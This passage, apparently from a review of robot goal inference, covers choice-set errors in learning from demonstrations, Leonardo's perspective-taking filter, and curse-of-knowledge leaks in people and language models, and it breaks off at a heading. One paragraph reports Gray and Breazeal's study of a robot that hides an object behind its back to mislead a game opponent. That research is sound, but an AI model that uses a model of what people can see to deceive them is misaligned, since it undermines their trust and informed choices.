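If the robot overestimates what the person can do, it counts trajectories they can't produce among their options. If one of these is better under the person's true reward than what they did, the robot gives the true reward a likelihood of 0. If their demonstration is also the best option under some other reward, the robot can become certain of that reward instead.

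A robot that underestimates the person cannot make this mistake under the same assumptions. The person chose the best trajectory in their real choice set, so it is also the best in any subset that contains it, and their true reward keeps a likelihood of 1. But other rewards may also have a likelihood of 1. In the extreme case, where the robot assumes the person could only have done what they did, every reward explains the demonstration equally well and the robot's belief stays at its prior.

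Waiting for a person to reveal their limits is unlikely to remove the need to guess them, because people trying to teach a robot do not show it their worst work. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and β is 5, the chance that they will flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

Their algorithm therefore builds a choice set around what the person did. It adds versions of each demonstration that contain small random errors, use fewer joystick commands, or vary the commands less from moment to moment. The person should be able to produce all of these. If most of them would have spilled more coffee, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

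Simulations compared a robot using this algorithm with three others. One had the true choice set, one assumed people could do anything, and one added only the random errors. Each simulated person had a specific handicap. One could see only a short distance while steering around lava, two could change their commands only every so often, and one had to get three cars through an obstacle course while controlling one at a time. The robot that assumed people could do anything was overconfident, while both versions that underestimated people were cautious. The full algorithm could infer from flawed demonstrations what people wanted.

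Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. Jonnavittula and Losey gave them three tasks and made each impossible to demonstrate properly. The students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker with noise added to the arm's movement, and carry coffee when moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the standard method learned to copy the flawed behaviour. The new algorithm estimated the intended reward more accurately and produced behaviour closer to what the students had been asked to show. The students also rated it higher.

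This is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence about people with disabilities. The students were about 22 years old on average, and their limits came from the controls rather than their bodies. Those limits were also the same for everyone and constant throughout a task, whereas a stiff shoulder can be worse in the morning. People can also do badly with a joystick because they misunderstand what it does, which calls for a different correction. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their algorithm needs tuning and that the right settings may depend on the environment.

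A robot can also misread capable people by underestimating them. For example, a skilled user might deliberately pour out three quarters of the coffee to make room for milk. We can add this as a third candidate goal, whose value falls as the amount spilled moves away from 75 per cent. With equal priors and all five trajectories in the choice set, the robot gives the correct goal a probability of 0.73. If it assumes that the user could only have spilled 75 or 100 per cent, it cannot distinguish "pour out three quarters" from "keep it upright" and gives each a probability of 0.44.

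### Should the robot assume a large or a small choice set?

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) seem to contradict this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, where they suggest that it may be safer to assume a large choice set.

They classified errors by how the choice set the robot assumes relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both sets is available to the person. They then simulated people moving through four grids with patches of lava, with 24 cases for each class of error. Regret is how much worse the robot performs, judged by the true reward, than it would have with the correct choice set. Negative regret means the error helped.

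| Class | Robot's assumed set | Is the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average for B3 came from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes they chose from. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that several shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred the opposite of the truth, that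 the person liked long routes and lava.

They also prove that errors can cancel out on average. Expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from their real options as from the options the robot assumes, and if the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. This shouldn't much reassure a designer who assumes people have the robot's abilities, because the errors will tend to go in the same direction, and someone who lacks the best option will often choose differently from someone who has it.

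Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set because it makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But the person with the joystick is in class B2, because the robot's set includes an option theirs lacks, carrying the cup upright. Enlarging the robot's set can improve matters by turning a B3 error into a B2 error, but it can't give the person the missing option. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated someone who considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's set contained one route this person never considered, which was enough to produce a regret of 0.67.

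The two papers also reach opposite conclusions about confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that robots tended to be underconfident when they added options and overconfident when they left some out, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse. This is partly because the proof assumes perfect choices. Under the Boltzmann formula, an extra option can raise or lower the robot's confidence. Suppose a woman with healthy shoulders takes the mug, and the robot gives M a probability of 0.88. If it wrongly assumes that she could also have taken a cup she values exactly as much as the mug, the probability falls to 0.81, because under M she might well have taken the cup instead. In the coffee example, the extra options made the robot more confident in a wrong conclusion.

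This can't be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey also found overconfidence in simulations where people chose imperfectly. How the choice sets were built probably matters too. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew theirs at random, which they admit is unrealistic, while Jonnavittula and Losey gave their simulated people specific handicaps. Jonnavittula and Losey's approach is more realistic for a robot that helps people with limited movement, so there is more reason to follow their advice.

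A designer can also do better than choosing a large or small set across the board. For each candidate goal, they can find the action that the self-model rates highest, then check whether this person could do it and how hard it would be. In the kitchen, fetching the mug is the best action under M, so the woman's shoulder matters a great deal. Her ability to bend down to the oven doesn't matter, because she would have no more reason to open it under one hypothesis than the other.

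## Allowing for different senses

Part of the tall robot's problem was that it could see into most of the open boxes in the row and the woman could not. If the robot worked out what she can see and ran its policy on her view instead of its own, it would have to pull boxes to look inside for cookies, as she does. Its probability of pulling one would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, the same as hers.

But it would also still pull a box with probability 0.6 when tidying, because that figure depends on how it lifts boxes, not on what it sees. A pull therefore no longer favours tidying by 3 to 1. Its likelihood ratio is now 1 to 1, as is the ratio for a box left alone. The robot stops drifting towards the wrong goal, but it can't find the right one until its designer also corrects for its body.

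### Leonardo's visibility filter

The robot Leonardo works out what a person can see by filtering its own observations. Suppose it faces a woman across a table, two metres away, and there is a block half a metre in front of the robot and 0.3 metres to its left. Breazeal and colleagues describe a procedure that would go as follows:

1. The robot's sensors give the block's position relative to the robot. Leonardo uses this to update its own beliefs, which also include where the woman is and which way she is facing.
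2. Leonardo converts the position into her frame of reference. For her, the block is 1.5 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the right.
3. It checks whether the block lies inside a cone that spreads out from her in the direction she is facing. The block is about 11 degrees off her line of sight, so it passes unless the cone is very narrow.
4. It drops the block if there is an occluder in the way, such as a barrier between her and the block.
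5. It feeds whatever remains into a second belief system, a copy of its own, which builds a model of what she believes.

In symbols, the second belief system receives

O′ = {P(o) : o ∈ O and V(o) = 1}

where O is the set of the robot's observations, V(o) is 1 if the person can see o and 0 if not, and P converts an observation into the person's frame of reference.

The second belief system has the same kind of memory as the robot's own, so it retains what she saw before someone put up a barrier, even if the object has changed since. A simpler design that kept one set of beliefs and labeled each object as visible to her or not would record only what she can see now.

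The filter has a lot to remove, because Leonardo also sees through cameras outside its eyes. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a version in which one stereo camera behind the robot's head detected people and another looked down on the workspace from above, so even someone sitting in Leonardo's place would have seen less than Leonardo did.

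### The hidden blue block

*Solving ambiguities with perspective taking* (Ros, Sisbot and colleagues, 2010) argues that a robot must be able to resolve ambiguous situations to interact fluently with people. *Perspective Taking* (Berlin, Gray and colleagues, 2006) first reported a teaching experiment with the robot Leonardo that shows how a person's view can settle what an ambiguous demonstration means.

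A teacher sits opposite a learner at a table with a pile of pegs and square blocks of different colours, each with a round hole. The teacher puts a peg in every hole she can see. A barrier hides the only blue block from her but not from the learner, so its hole stays empty. She does this twice, with the blocks arranged differently. The learner could conclude that the rule is "fill all the holes" or "fill all but the blue one".

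Leonardo learns a task by comparing its beliefs before and after each demonstration and listing rules that would account for the change. With perspective-taking, it does the same with its model of the teacher's beliefs. It then considered two rules, "all" and "all but blue", and chose "all". Without perspective-taking, it considered only "all but blue".

Bayes' rule shows why the filter matters so much. Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for "all", since "all but blue" is an odd thing to teach. A teacher who wants every hole filled has a 0.05 probability of skipping a block she can see, while one who wants the blue block left out always skips it. The other blocks don't matter, because both rules require placing them.

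Without the filter, the robot assumes that the teacher can see the blue block. Two empty blue holes then have a likelihood of 0.05² under "all" and 1 under "all but blue":

P(all) = (0.9 × 0.05²) / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.02

With the filter, the blue block is missing from the robot's model of what she sees. She would leave it empty under either rule, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of "all" stays at 0.9.

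That 0.9 is just the prior. The filter prevents a wrong conclusion, but it gives the robot no information about what the teacher would want done with a block she has never seen. In an earlier button-pressing task, Breazeal and colleagues had the robot ask the teacher. A person taught Leonardo to turn on all the buttons while barriers hid two blue ones from her. Her viewpoint and Leonardo's led to different goals, so Leonardo pointed to a hidden button and gave her a questioning look. It was programmed to repeat the gesture every 45 seconds until she answered yes or no.

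The block experiment is a weak test of the filter. The physical robot could not handle pegs, so the teacher used a mouse to move blocks in a virtual world. Berlin and colleagues treated the viewpoint of the virtual camera that drew the scene as hers, so the robot never had to estimate where she was looking from. They also programmed the robot to prefer the rule inferred from the teacher's view whenever the two views disagreed. The experiment shows that a correct view of what the teacher sees can lead to the intended rule, but not how often a robot in a kitchen would get that view right.

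### How people learned the same rule

Breazeal and colleagues also gave the task to 41 people. Twenty watched a live teacher and then showed what they had learned on a new set of blocks. The other 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations, with no teacher present, and picked the best match from a set of pictures.

| | "All" | "All but blue" | Some other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live teacher (20 people) | 6 (30%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (65%) |
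| Still images (21 people) | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) | 8 (38%) |

The robot's choice matched the most popular human rule in both conditions and in the experiment's other three tasks. Breazeal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that perspective-taking directs the robot's attention much as it directs a person's. But with a live teacher, only 30 per cent of people chose the most popular rule, "all". The 65 per cent who did something else showed little agreement, and some of them followed rules about the number of blocks or their spatial arrangement, which the robot could not represent.

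The two groups did differ, though. Among people who chose one of the two expected rules, six of the seven with a live teacher chose "all", and 12 of the 13 who saw still images chose "all but blue". The teacher's presence is the most likely reason, although the groups also gave their answers in different ways.

Another task tested the change of viewpoint with nothing hidden. The teacher spelled "LiT" in blocks so that it read correctly from her side of the table, and learners had to build "the same thing". Fourteen of the 20 who watched her rotated the word so that it read correctly from their own side. All 21 who saw still images copied it backwards, as it had looked to them. Leonardo rotated the word when it used perspective-taking and otherwise copied it backwards.

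### What a filter cannot supply

Every observation in O′ comes from O, so the filter can remove things the person doesn't sense but can't add things that only she senses. She might smell milk burning, hear a timer that a robot without a microphone misses, or see what is behind a cereal packet that blocks the robot's camera.

*Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) uses a later version of the system, which generates the person's view from the robot's model of the world before transforming and filtering it. This should let the robot credit her with seeing an object that it remembers but can't currently see. The robot still can't credit her with seeing something it has never known about.

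Suppose the woman lifts a closed cookie tin from a shelf and puts it back unopened. She either wants cookies or is wiping the shelf, and the robot initially gives each explanation a probability of 0.5. Someone wiping the shelf would put the tin back unopened with probability 0.9, whether it was full or empty. Someone who wanted cookies would put it back unopened with probability 0.05 if it was full and 0.9 if it was empty.

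The woman can feel that the tin is empty. The robot can't feel the tin's weight and assumes it is full, so it gives cookies a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.05. The correct probability is 0.50, because she is equally likely to put back an empty tin whichever goal she has. No setting of the cone would fix this, because the robot never received the information it needed.

One remedy is for the robot to stay uncertain about whether the tin is empty. If it allows a 30 per cent chance that the tin is empty, the likelihood under the cookie goal becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.305, and the probability that she wants cookies rises to 0.25. This is still too low, but the robot is much less likely to act on the wrong goal. But the designer has to think of the possibility beforehand, and can't do so for everything a person might smell or feel.

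Extra sensors sometimes help. A robot with a microphone can hear the timer, and if the designer extends the filter to sound, the filter can remove the timer from the model of someone who is out of earshot. It is easier to give a robot more senses than its users have and filter out the excess than to reconstruct what the robot missed.

### When the robot misjudges what someone can see

The filter also fails when V is wrong. Breazeal and colleagues note that Leonardo allows only for occlusions it can detect. A glass cupboard door might look clear from the robot's side while reflections hide the contents from the woman. The robot would then treat the blue block as visible to her, and its probability for "all" would fall to 0.02, the same as with no filter.

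The opposite error is just as large. Suppose the teacher can see over the barrier and is leaving the blue hole empty on purpose. If the robot thinks the barrier blocks her view, it keeps the probability of "all" at 0.9 when it should be 0.02. More demonstrations won't help, because the robot discards the block every time.

Leonardo's V can only be 0 or 1, but a robot that is unsure can use a probability instead. If v is the probability that the teacher can see the blue block, the likelihood of two empty blue holes under "all" is (1 − v) + v × 0.05². This assumes that the block was either visible in both demonstrations or hidden in both.

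| Probability that she can see the block | Probability of "all" after two demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 (block filtered out) | 0.90 |

Even a 10 per cent doubt that she can see the block leads the robot to give the rules almost equal probability, because a hidden block explains two omissions much better than two slips do. If the robot treated her view in each demonstration as independent, it would count the same barrier as two separate coincidences and give "all" a probability of only 0.16.

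People also fail to notice things in plain sight, but Gray and Breazeal's system treats a person as knowing where a cup is if and only if they appear to have seen it there. Their study tested this model by having a robot choose movements to control what an opponent saw. In the game, the robot put either a football or a cylinder in its goal, and the opponent won by playing the same object. The robot carried the football openly and the cylinder behind its back. Of 41 people who watched a video from the opponent's position, 31 chose the football, so the robot's model of their view was good enough to mislead most of them.

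After a second video showed the robot's hidden hand, fifteen people had no preference between the objects. Gray and Breazeal judged from the written comments that six of these people were confused or had missed part of the video, and some did not seem to have noticed the cylinder even then. A few comments, read informally, are weak evidence of how often people overlook things, but a cone cannot detect this kind of lapse at all.

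A designer can allow for inattention by raising the assumed chance that the teacher skips a visible block. If that chance is set at 30 per cent, two empty blue holes reduce the probability of "all" to 0.45 instead of 0.02.

People sometimes ignore objects because they regard them as someone else's. In another task in the block experiment, the teacher put markers on her own red and green blocks and ignored the learner's blocks, which were in plain view. Sixteen of the 20 people who watched her learned the rule about colour, compared with seven of the 21 who saw still images. Most of the others in the image group chose a more complicated rule about shape that accounted for every block on the table. A robot that tested only for line of sight would still count the learner's blocks, so it also needs a way to judge which objects the teacher is dealing with.

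### Directions from a partner who sees more

Ignoring what a partner can see can also make instructions less effective. Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, simulated a leader that guides a follower to an object, such as an apple, in a virtual home. The leader had the exact coordinates of every object, while the follower could detect only objects within two metres and a 90-degree field of view. The leader saw the target in 35 per cent of 100 episodes, but the team succeeded in only 17 per cent.

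In one failure, the leader told the follower to move left because the apple was to the leader's own left. The follower, which was facing a different way, moved to its own left and hit a wall. The leader had skipped the second step of Leonardo's procedure, which is to convert positions into the other's frame of reference.

Baek and colleagues attribute the 18-point gap to failed communication, but their design makes this hard to establish. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. Its prompt contained both agents' information and an instruction not to let the follower use the leader's, so the two never had truly separate knowledge. Finding the target was also difficult for an agent working alone. A fully sighted agent succeeded in 16 per cent of episodes, about as often as the team, and one with the follower's limited view succeeded in 11 per cent. The team's advantage over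 the limited agent could be due to chance. When Baek and colleagues reran its failed episodes with twice the time limit, it succeeded in seven more, six of them within the original limit.

The follower could ask for clarification when an instruction did not fit what it saw. It asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both cases. This is only a correlation, although Baek and colleagues treat the questions as the cause of success. A follower that starts near a recognisable landmark may find it easier to ask a useful question and to reach the target. They report no separate results for teams whose follower could not ask questions, which would be the obvious comparison.

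The study also concerns instruction rather than goal inference, since both agents knew the target from the start. It illustrates how a model can confuse its own view with its partner's, but the 18-point gap does not estimate how often that confusion would cause a robot to misread a person's goal.

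## Allowing for different knowledge

A visibility filter lets a robot work out what a person can see now, but her actions also depend on what she saw earlier. Suppose a household robot and a woman both watch her husband put cookies in box A and chips in box B and close the lids. She goes out, and he swaps the snacks. When she comes back, she and the robot see the same two closed boxes, and she opens box A.

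She has no reason to think the cookies have moved, so she probably wants cookies. To infer this, the robot has to run its policy on a belief it knows is false. If the simulation includes the robot's own knowledge of the swap, the robot may conclude that she wants the chips. People make a similar mistake, known as the curse of knowledge, when what they know affects their estimate of what someone else believes.

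### The bias in people

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had 51 business students predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports that ended in 1979. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accurate guesses, so it paid them to ignore the extra figure. Their guesses still moved towards it. Camerer and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

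estimate of the other's forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × the other's forecast

If the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company actually earned $4.00, then w is 0.4 when people who know the actual earnings guess that the group predicted $3.40. When w is 0, people's own knowledge doesn't affect their guess, and when w is 1, they assume that everyone knows what they know.

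The bias was hard to remove. Thirteen students learned the right answer after each guess, and they did no better than 19 who got no feedback, though both groups were small. Two other groups of nine traded assets whose payout depended on the first group's predictions, and trading roughly halved the bias. Students who did not know the 1980 earnings guessed the first group's predictions without systematic error, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused the bias.

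In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the same bias in reasoning about false beliefs. Their participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the four containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red an average of 34 per cent, while those who knew only that it was in "another container" gave it 23 per cent. For the blue container, where Vicki had left the violin, the averages were 59 and 71 per cent.

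A third group knew that the violin was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, and put the chance that the other person would look in the red one at only 19 per cent. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge affects their predictions when it points to somewhere the other person might plausibly look. Adults clearly understand that people can have false beliefs, but *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* takes the experiment to show that they can still have trouble predicting what someone with a false belief will do.

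The effect is probably smaller than it first appeared. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people. The bias had an overall Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study. When their results are pooled, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average rating of about 26 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent among people who didn't know where the violin was.

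There is also reason to question what these ratings measure. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red container more highly than the ignorant group did. So did people who read only that the sister had rearranged the containers. Neither group had private knowledge that pointed to red.

Farrar and Ostojić (2018) thought the weaker results might have arisen because some participants saw Vicki as unlike themselves. In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, they describe three experiments in which 1,308 people reasoned about someone from their own ethnic group, someone from another group, or a dog. In the first experiment, the average rating for a ball's location rose from 27 to 39 per cent when participants knew the ball was there. This bias was at least as large for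 the dog as for the person from the participant's own group, but participants might have thought the dog could smell the ball, so Farrar and Ostojić redesigned the task to rule this out. When they combined all three experiments, they found the bias in every condition and no effect of social distance. Knowing that someone is very different from oneself does not seem to be enough to prevent the bias.

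One explanation, which Farrar and Ostojić attribute to Epley and colleagues (2004), is that people start from their own point of view and adjust away from it in steps, but stop too soon. In the formula, w starts at 1 and falls with each step. If each step halved w, someone who stopped after three steps would still have a w of about 0.13.

### The same bias in a robot

Return to the woman who opens box A after the swap. Suppose that people open the box they believe holds what they want with probability 0.9, and the other box with probability 0.1. Let w be the weight of the robot's own knowledge in its simulation of her belief. The robot predicts her action by mixing what she would do if she knew about the swap with what she would do if she didn't:

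P(opens A | wants cookies) = (1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8w

P(opens A | wants chips) = (1 − w) × 0.1 + w × 0.9 = 0.1 + 0.8w

These add up to 1, so if the robot starts with equal priors, its probability that she wants cookies is 0.9 − 0.8w. With no leak, this probability is 0.9. At w = 0.5 it is 0.5, and the robot learns nothing from her action. At w = 1 it is 0.1. The robot then infers that she wants chips and sees that she has already opened the box of chips, so it has no reason to help.

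If the husband swaps the snacks on three days and she opens the box that held the cookies before the swap each time, a robot with w = 0.25 raises its probability for cookies from 0.70 after the first day to 0.93 after the third. A robot with w = 0.75 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.07. A leak below 0.5 therefore slows the robot's inference, while a leak above 0.5 makes it more confident in the wrong goal.

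We can put the human results on the same scale by assuming that someone who knew where the violin was would certainly look there. Knowing the location raised the estimates of Birch and Bloom's participants from 23 to 34 per cent, which is 11 of a possible 77 points, so w is about 0.14. The pooled replications give about 0.06. A robot with these values would give cookies a probability of 0.79 or 0.85, so a robot only as biased as the average person would usually still infer the right goal. The average could hide large differences between people, though, and software can easily have a w of 1.

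A value of w above zero can be correct. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the woman saw the swap through the window, the robot should use w = 0.3 and give cookies a probability of 0.66. If she certainly saw it, w should be 1, and a robot that treated her as ignorant would give cookies a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.1. The same w produces the same output whether it comes from a programming error or from reasonable doubt about what she knows, so a designer has to ask whether the woman could have found out about the swap.

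### How the robot's knowledge gets into its model of her

A robot can store its own beliefs and the woman's in separate lists and still mix them up. Suppose its programmer creates her list by copying the robot's list of objects, but both lists point to the same record for box A. When the robot updates that record after the swap, it also changes the belief it attributes to her. To keep the beliefs separate, the programmer has to copy the record as well as the list.

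Some designs cannot represent a false belief. The SOM agents described earlier didn't need to, because both players could see the whole grid. A robot that used the same method in the kitchen would feed the true contents of the boxes into its policy, and w would be 1 even if the code worked as intended.

The robot can also misjudge what the person knows. If its tracker loses the woman as she leaves and keeps her last known position, the robot will treat her as having watched the swap. If she hears about the swap by phone, the robot will wrongly assume she doesn't know about it. And if the robot doesn't see the swap, it will correctly infer that she wants cookies, but will expect to find them in box A and won't be able to tell her where they are.

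A robot that infers the right goal from her beliefs still has to translate it into its own beliefs before it can help. Breazeal and colleagues describe how the robot Leonardo does this. It takes the object she wants, as she believes it to be, and searches its own beliefs for an object that shares certain properties. Here it should match the kind of food, which leads it to the cookies in box B. If it matched the location, it would look for "the thing in box A" and give her the chips.

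Building up a person's beliefs from what she has observed is safer than starting with everything the robot knows and removing what she doesn't. The second approach resembles Epley and colleagues' account of people, and it wrongly attributes to her anything the designer forgets to remove. Leonardo takes the first approach, passing filtered observations to a second belief system. However, she may have learned things before the robot arrived or while it was charging, and the robot will underestimate what she knows unless it allows for this.

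### Leonardo's false-belief tasks

The sealed-box test described earlier was the first of four tasks that Breazeal and colleagues gave to Leonardo and to the same 20 people. In each task, an actor looked for cookies or chips that an experimenter had hidden. The participants could hand over only one packet of food per task, and could gesture but not speak.

- Task 1 was the sealed-box test. Nobody moved the food, so it tests goal inference without a false belief.
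- In Task 2, the experimenter swapped the contents while the actor was out of the room, as in the example above.
- In Task 3, cookies were in box A and chips in box B, both padlocked. The key to A lay in plain view, while the key to B was sealed in box C. After another unseen swap, the actor tried to open C. Someone who reasoned from the actor's beliefs would infer that the actor wanted the key to B, and therefore the chips. Someone who reasoned from the real contents would infer cookies.
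- Task 4 had two actors, and only the second saw the swap. Each later tried to open box A. The first (4a) was after the food that used to be there, and the second (4b) was after the food that was there now.

| Task | Actor's belief | Right item | Helpful gesture | Other or no action | Wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | False | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | False | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
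| 4a | False | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4b | True | 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The gestures were sometimes nearly as useful as the food. In Task 3, for example, five people pointed the actor towards the right box, lock or key.

If participants had been projecting their own knowledge, they should have chosen the wrong item more often when the actor had a false belief. They chose the wrong item 3 times out of 60 when the actor's belief was false and 6 times out of 40 when it was true. These numbers are too small to show that false beliefs were easier, but a strong curse of knowledge wouldn't produce them. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the food was and who knew what. In Task 4b, some may have confused the two actors.

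Leonardo opened the box containing the right food in every task when it had its remote control. Without the remote, it pointed to the food's real location in Tasks 2 and 4a, and to the available key in Task 3. It did nothing in Tasks 1 and 4b, because the actor was already at the right box. Breazeal and colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot and were surprised by how many made mistakes.

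The comparison favours the robot, though. Its motion-capture system also identified each actor and tracked where their head was pointing, because each wore a distinctive pattern of markers. A robot with ordinary cameras would have to work out who was in the room and which packet went where, and a mistake about either could lead it to attribute the wrong beliefs to someone. Leonardo also had hand-written schemas that covered these tasks. Its software stored a separate history for each actor, so it did not have to remember the swap under the same conditions as a person.

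Leonardo's results therefore show that its architecture can keep two sets of beliefs apart when it has good information about who saw what.

### Whether language models leak

A robot that uses a language model as its simulator often puts everything in one context window, the text the model can use when it answers. The designer might write that the husband swapped the snacks and that the woman did not see him, then ask what she will do. The model has to make its prediction without treating the swap as something she knows, and it has no separate store for her beliefs.

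Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave Birch and Bloom's task to several OpenAI models for a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume from a workshop on theory of mind in AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The 1,350 trials differed in the characters' names, the objects, the colours and what the model knew about the new location.

GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. It gave the original container a probability of about 100 per cent in every condition, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini gave the original container 12 to 35 per cent, because it tended to answer where the object might be instead of where the character would look. GPT-4o gave it 43 per cent when the prompt did not mention the new location and about 77 per cent when it did, which is the reverse of the human bias. Some of GPT-4o's wrong answers were based on the character returning to the same position in the room, whichever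 container now stood there.

Yongsatianchot's results show that a model can reason badly about false beliefs without showing the human bias. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5 would avoid leaks in other tasks, because this one is a short, well-known puzzle that asks explicitly where someone will look. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, about half of its reasoning traces referred to published research.

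*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used a less direct test and included newer models. Each model played a character in a scene whose description included a fact the character could not know, such as what was said in a conversation out of earshot. Zhang paired each scene with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. The score was how often the model's replies used the fact from their own scene, minus how often they used the twin's fact, so that lucky guesses cancelled out. A score of 100 points would mean that every reply leaked the hidden fact.

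The 11 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, averaged 67 points when the character did not know the language being spoken and 72 when the character could not hear the speech. Most answered correctly when Zhang asked directly what the character could perceive. In one reply, a character who did not speak the language said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was hidden. Like people, models can understand that someone lacks a piece of information and still fail to leave it out.

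The leaks also affected actions, which are closer to what a robot needs to predict. Four of the open-weight models chose between two places for the character to search. Changing the hidden fact from place B to place A made them choose A 49 to 63 percentage points more often. If we treat these figures as values of w, a robot with the same leak would assign a probability between 0.40 and 0.51 to the woman wanting cookies. This comparison is rough, because Zhang tested what a model does as a character and did not ask it to infer anyone's goal.

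Most of the proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point in Zhang's four main conditions, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored up to 36, though raising its reasoning effort in one condition cut its score from 26 to 3. All six could still report information when the character was entitled to know it, so they weren't avoiding leaks by saying nothing.

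Good behaviour with one prompt did not always carry over to another. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, the score of one open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, rose from 0 to 62 points. A combination of changes to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at 1 point or below. A designer should therefore test the prompt the robot will use, and test it again whenever its format changes.

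The most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact out of the input. Zhang's program replaced each event the character could not fully perceive with whatever the character could still observe, such as someone putting something away. This reduced the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero and left their use of permitted information almost unchanged. Deleting the event also stopped the leak in the four models Zhang checked, but the characters then mentioned the part they should have noticed in only 32 per cent of replies. Models asked to filter the scene themselves lost much of the information the characters were allowed to use.

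In the kitchen, a designer could do this with two calls to the model. In the first, the designer would give the model only the woman's history and ask what she wants: cookies went into A, chips went into B, she went out, and she has now opened A. In the second, the designer would give the model that answer and the robot's own knowledge, and ask how to help. If she had seen her husband moving packets without seeing which ones, the first call should include that too, because she may suspect a swap. The method still depends on the robot having a correct record of what she saw. Zhang assumed such a record, and used short scenes with one hidden fact each.

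Interests, as well as knowledge, can leak from a shared prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, gave language models the transcript of a finished negotiation and asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. Each model also had a table showing its own interests as an outside reader. The models named the right top priority 67 per cent of the time when this table matched the negotiator's real priorities, but only 52 per cent when it was inverted, although the transcript was identical.

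The models looked better at understanding the negotiator when they happened to have the same priorities. A test of a robot can be misleading for the same reason. If nobody swaps the snacks, the woman and the robot have the same belief, and the robot gives cookies a probability of 0.9 whatever the value of w.

### Telling someone what they don't know

A leak can also stop the robot from correcting the woman's mistake. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that decides when to speak by comparing what it expects the person to do now with what it would expect them to do after hearing a certain fact. It shares the fact if the difference between the two plans, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is larger than the penalty for interrupting. The assistant keeps several samples of what the person might believe and updates each one according to what they would have observed.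 In a simulated cooking game and a simulated household, it cooperated with people better than the alternatives Ying and colleagues tested, including one based on a language model.

Suppose the robot knows that the woman wants cookies and is deciding whether to tell her about the swap before she opens a box. If told, she would open B with probability 0.9. The table shows how much the robot would expect telling her to change her plan, along with its probability for cookies from the earlier example.

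| Leak (w) | Probability of "wants cookies" after she opens A | Expected change in her plan if told |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the penalty for interrupting her is 0.5, a robot with w = 0.5 stays silent even when it knows her goal, because it overestimates the chance that she knows where the cookies are. So even a robot that is told her goal needs an accurate model of what she knows.

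### Predicting people who have the bias

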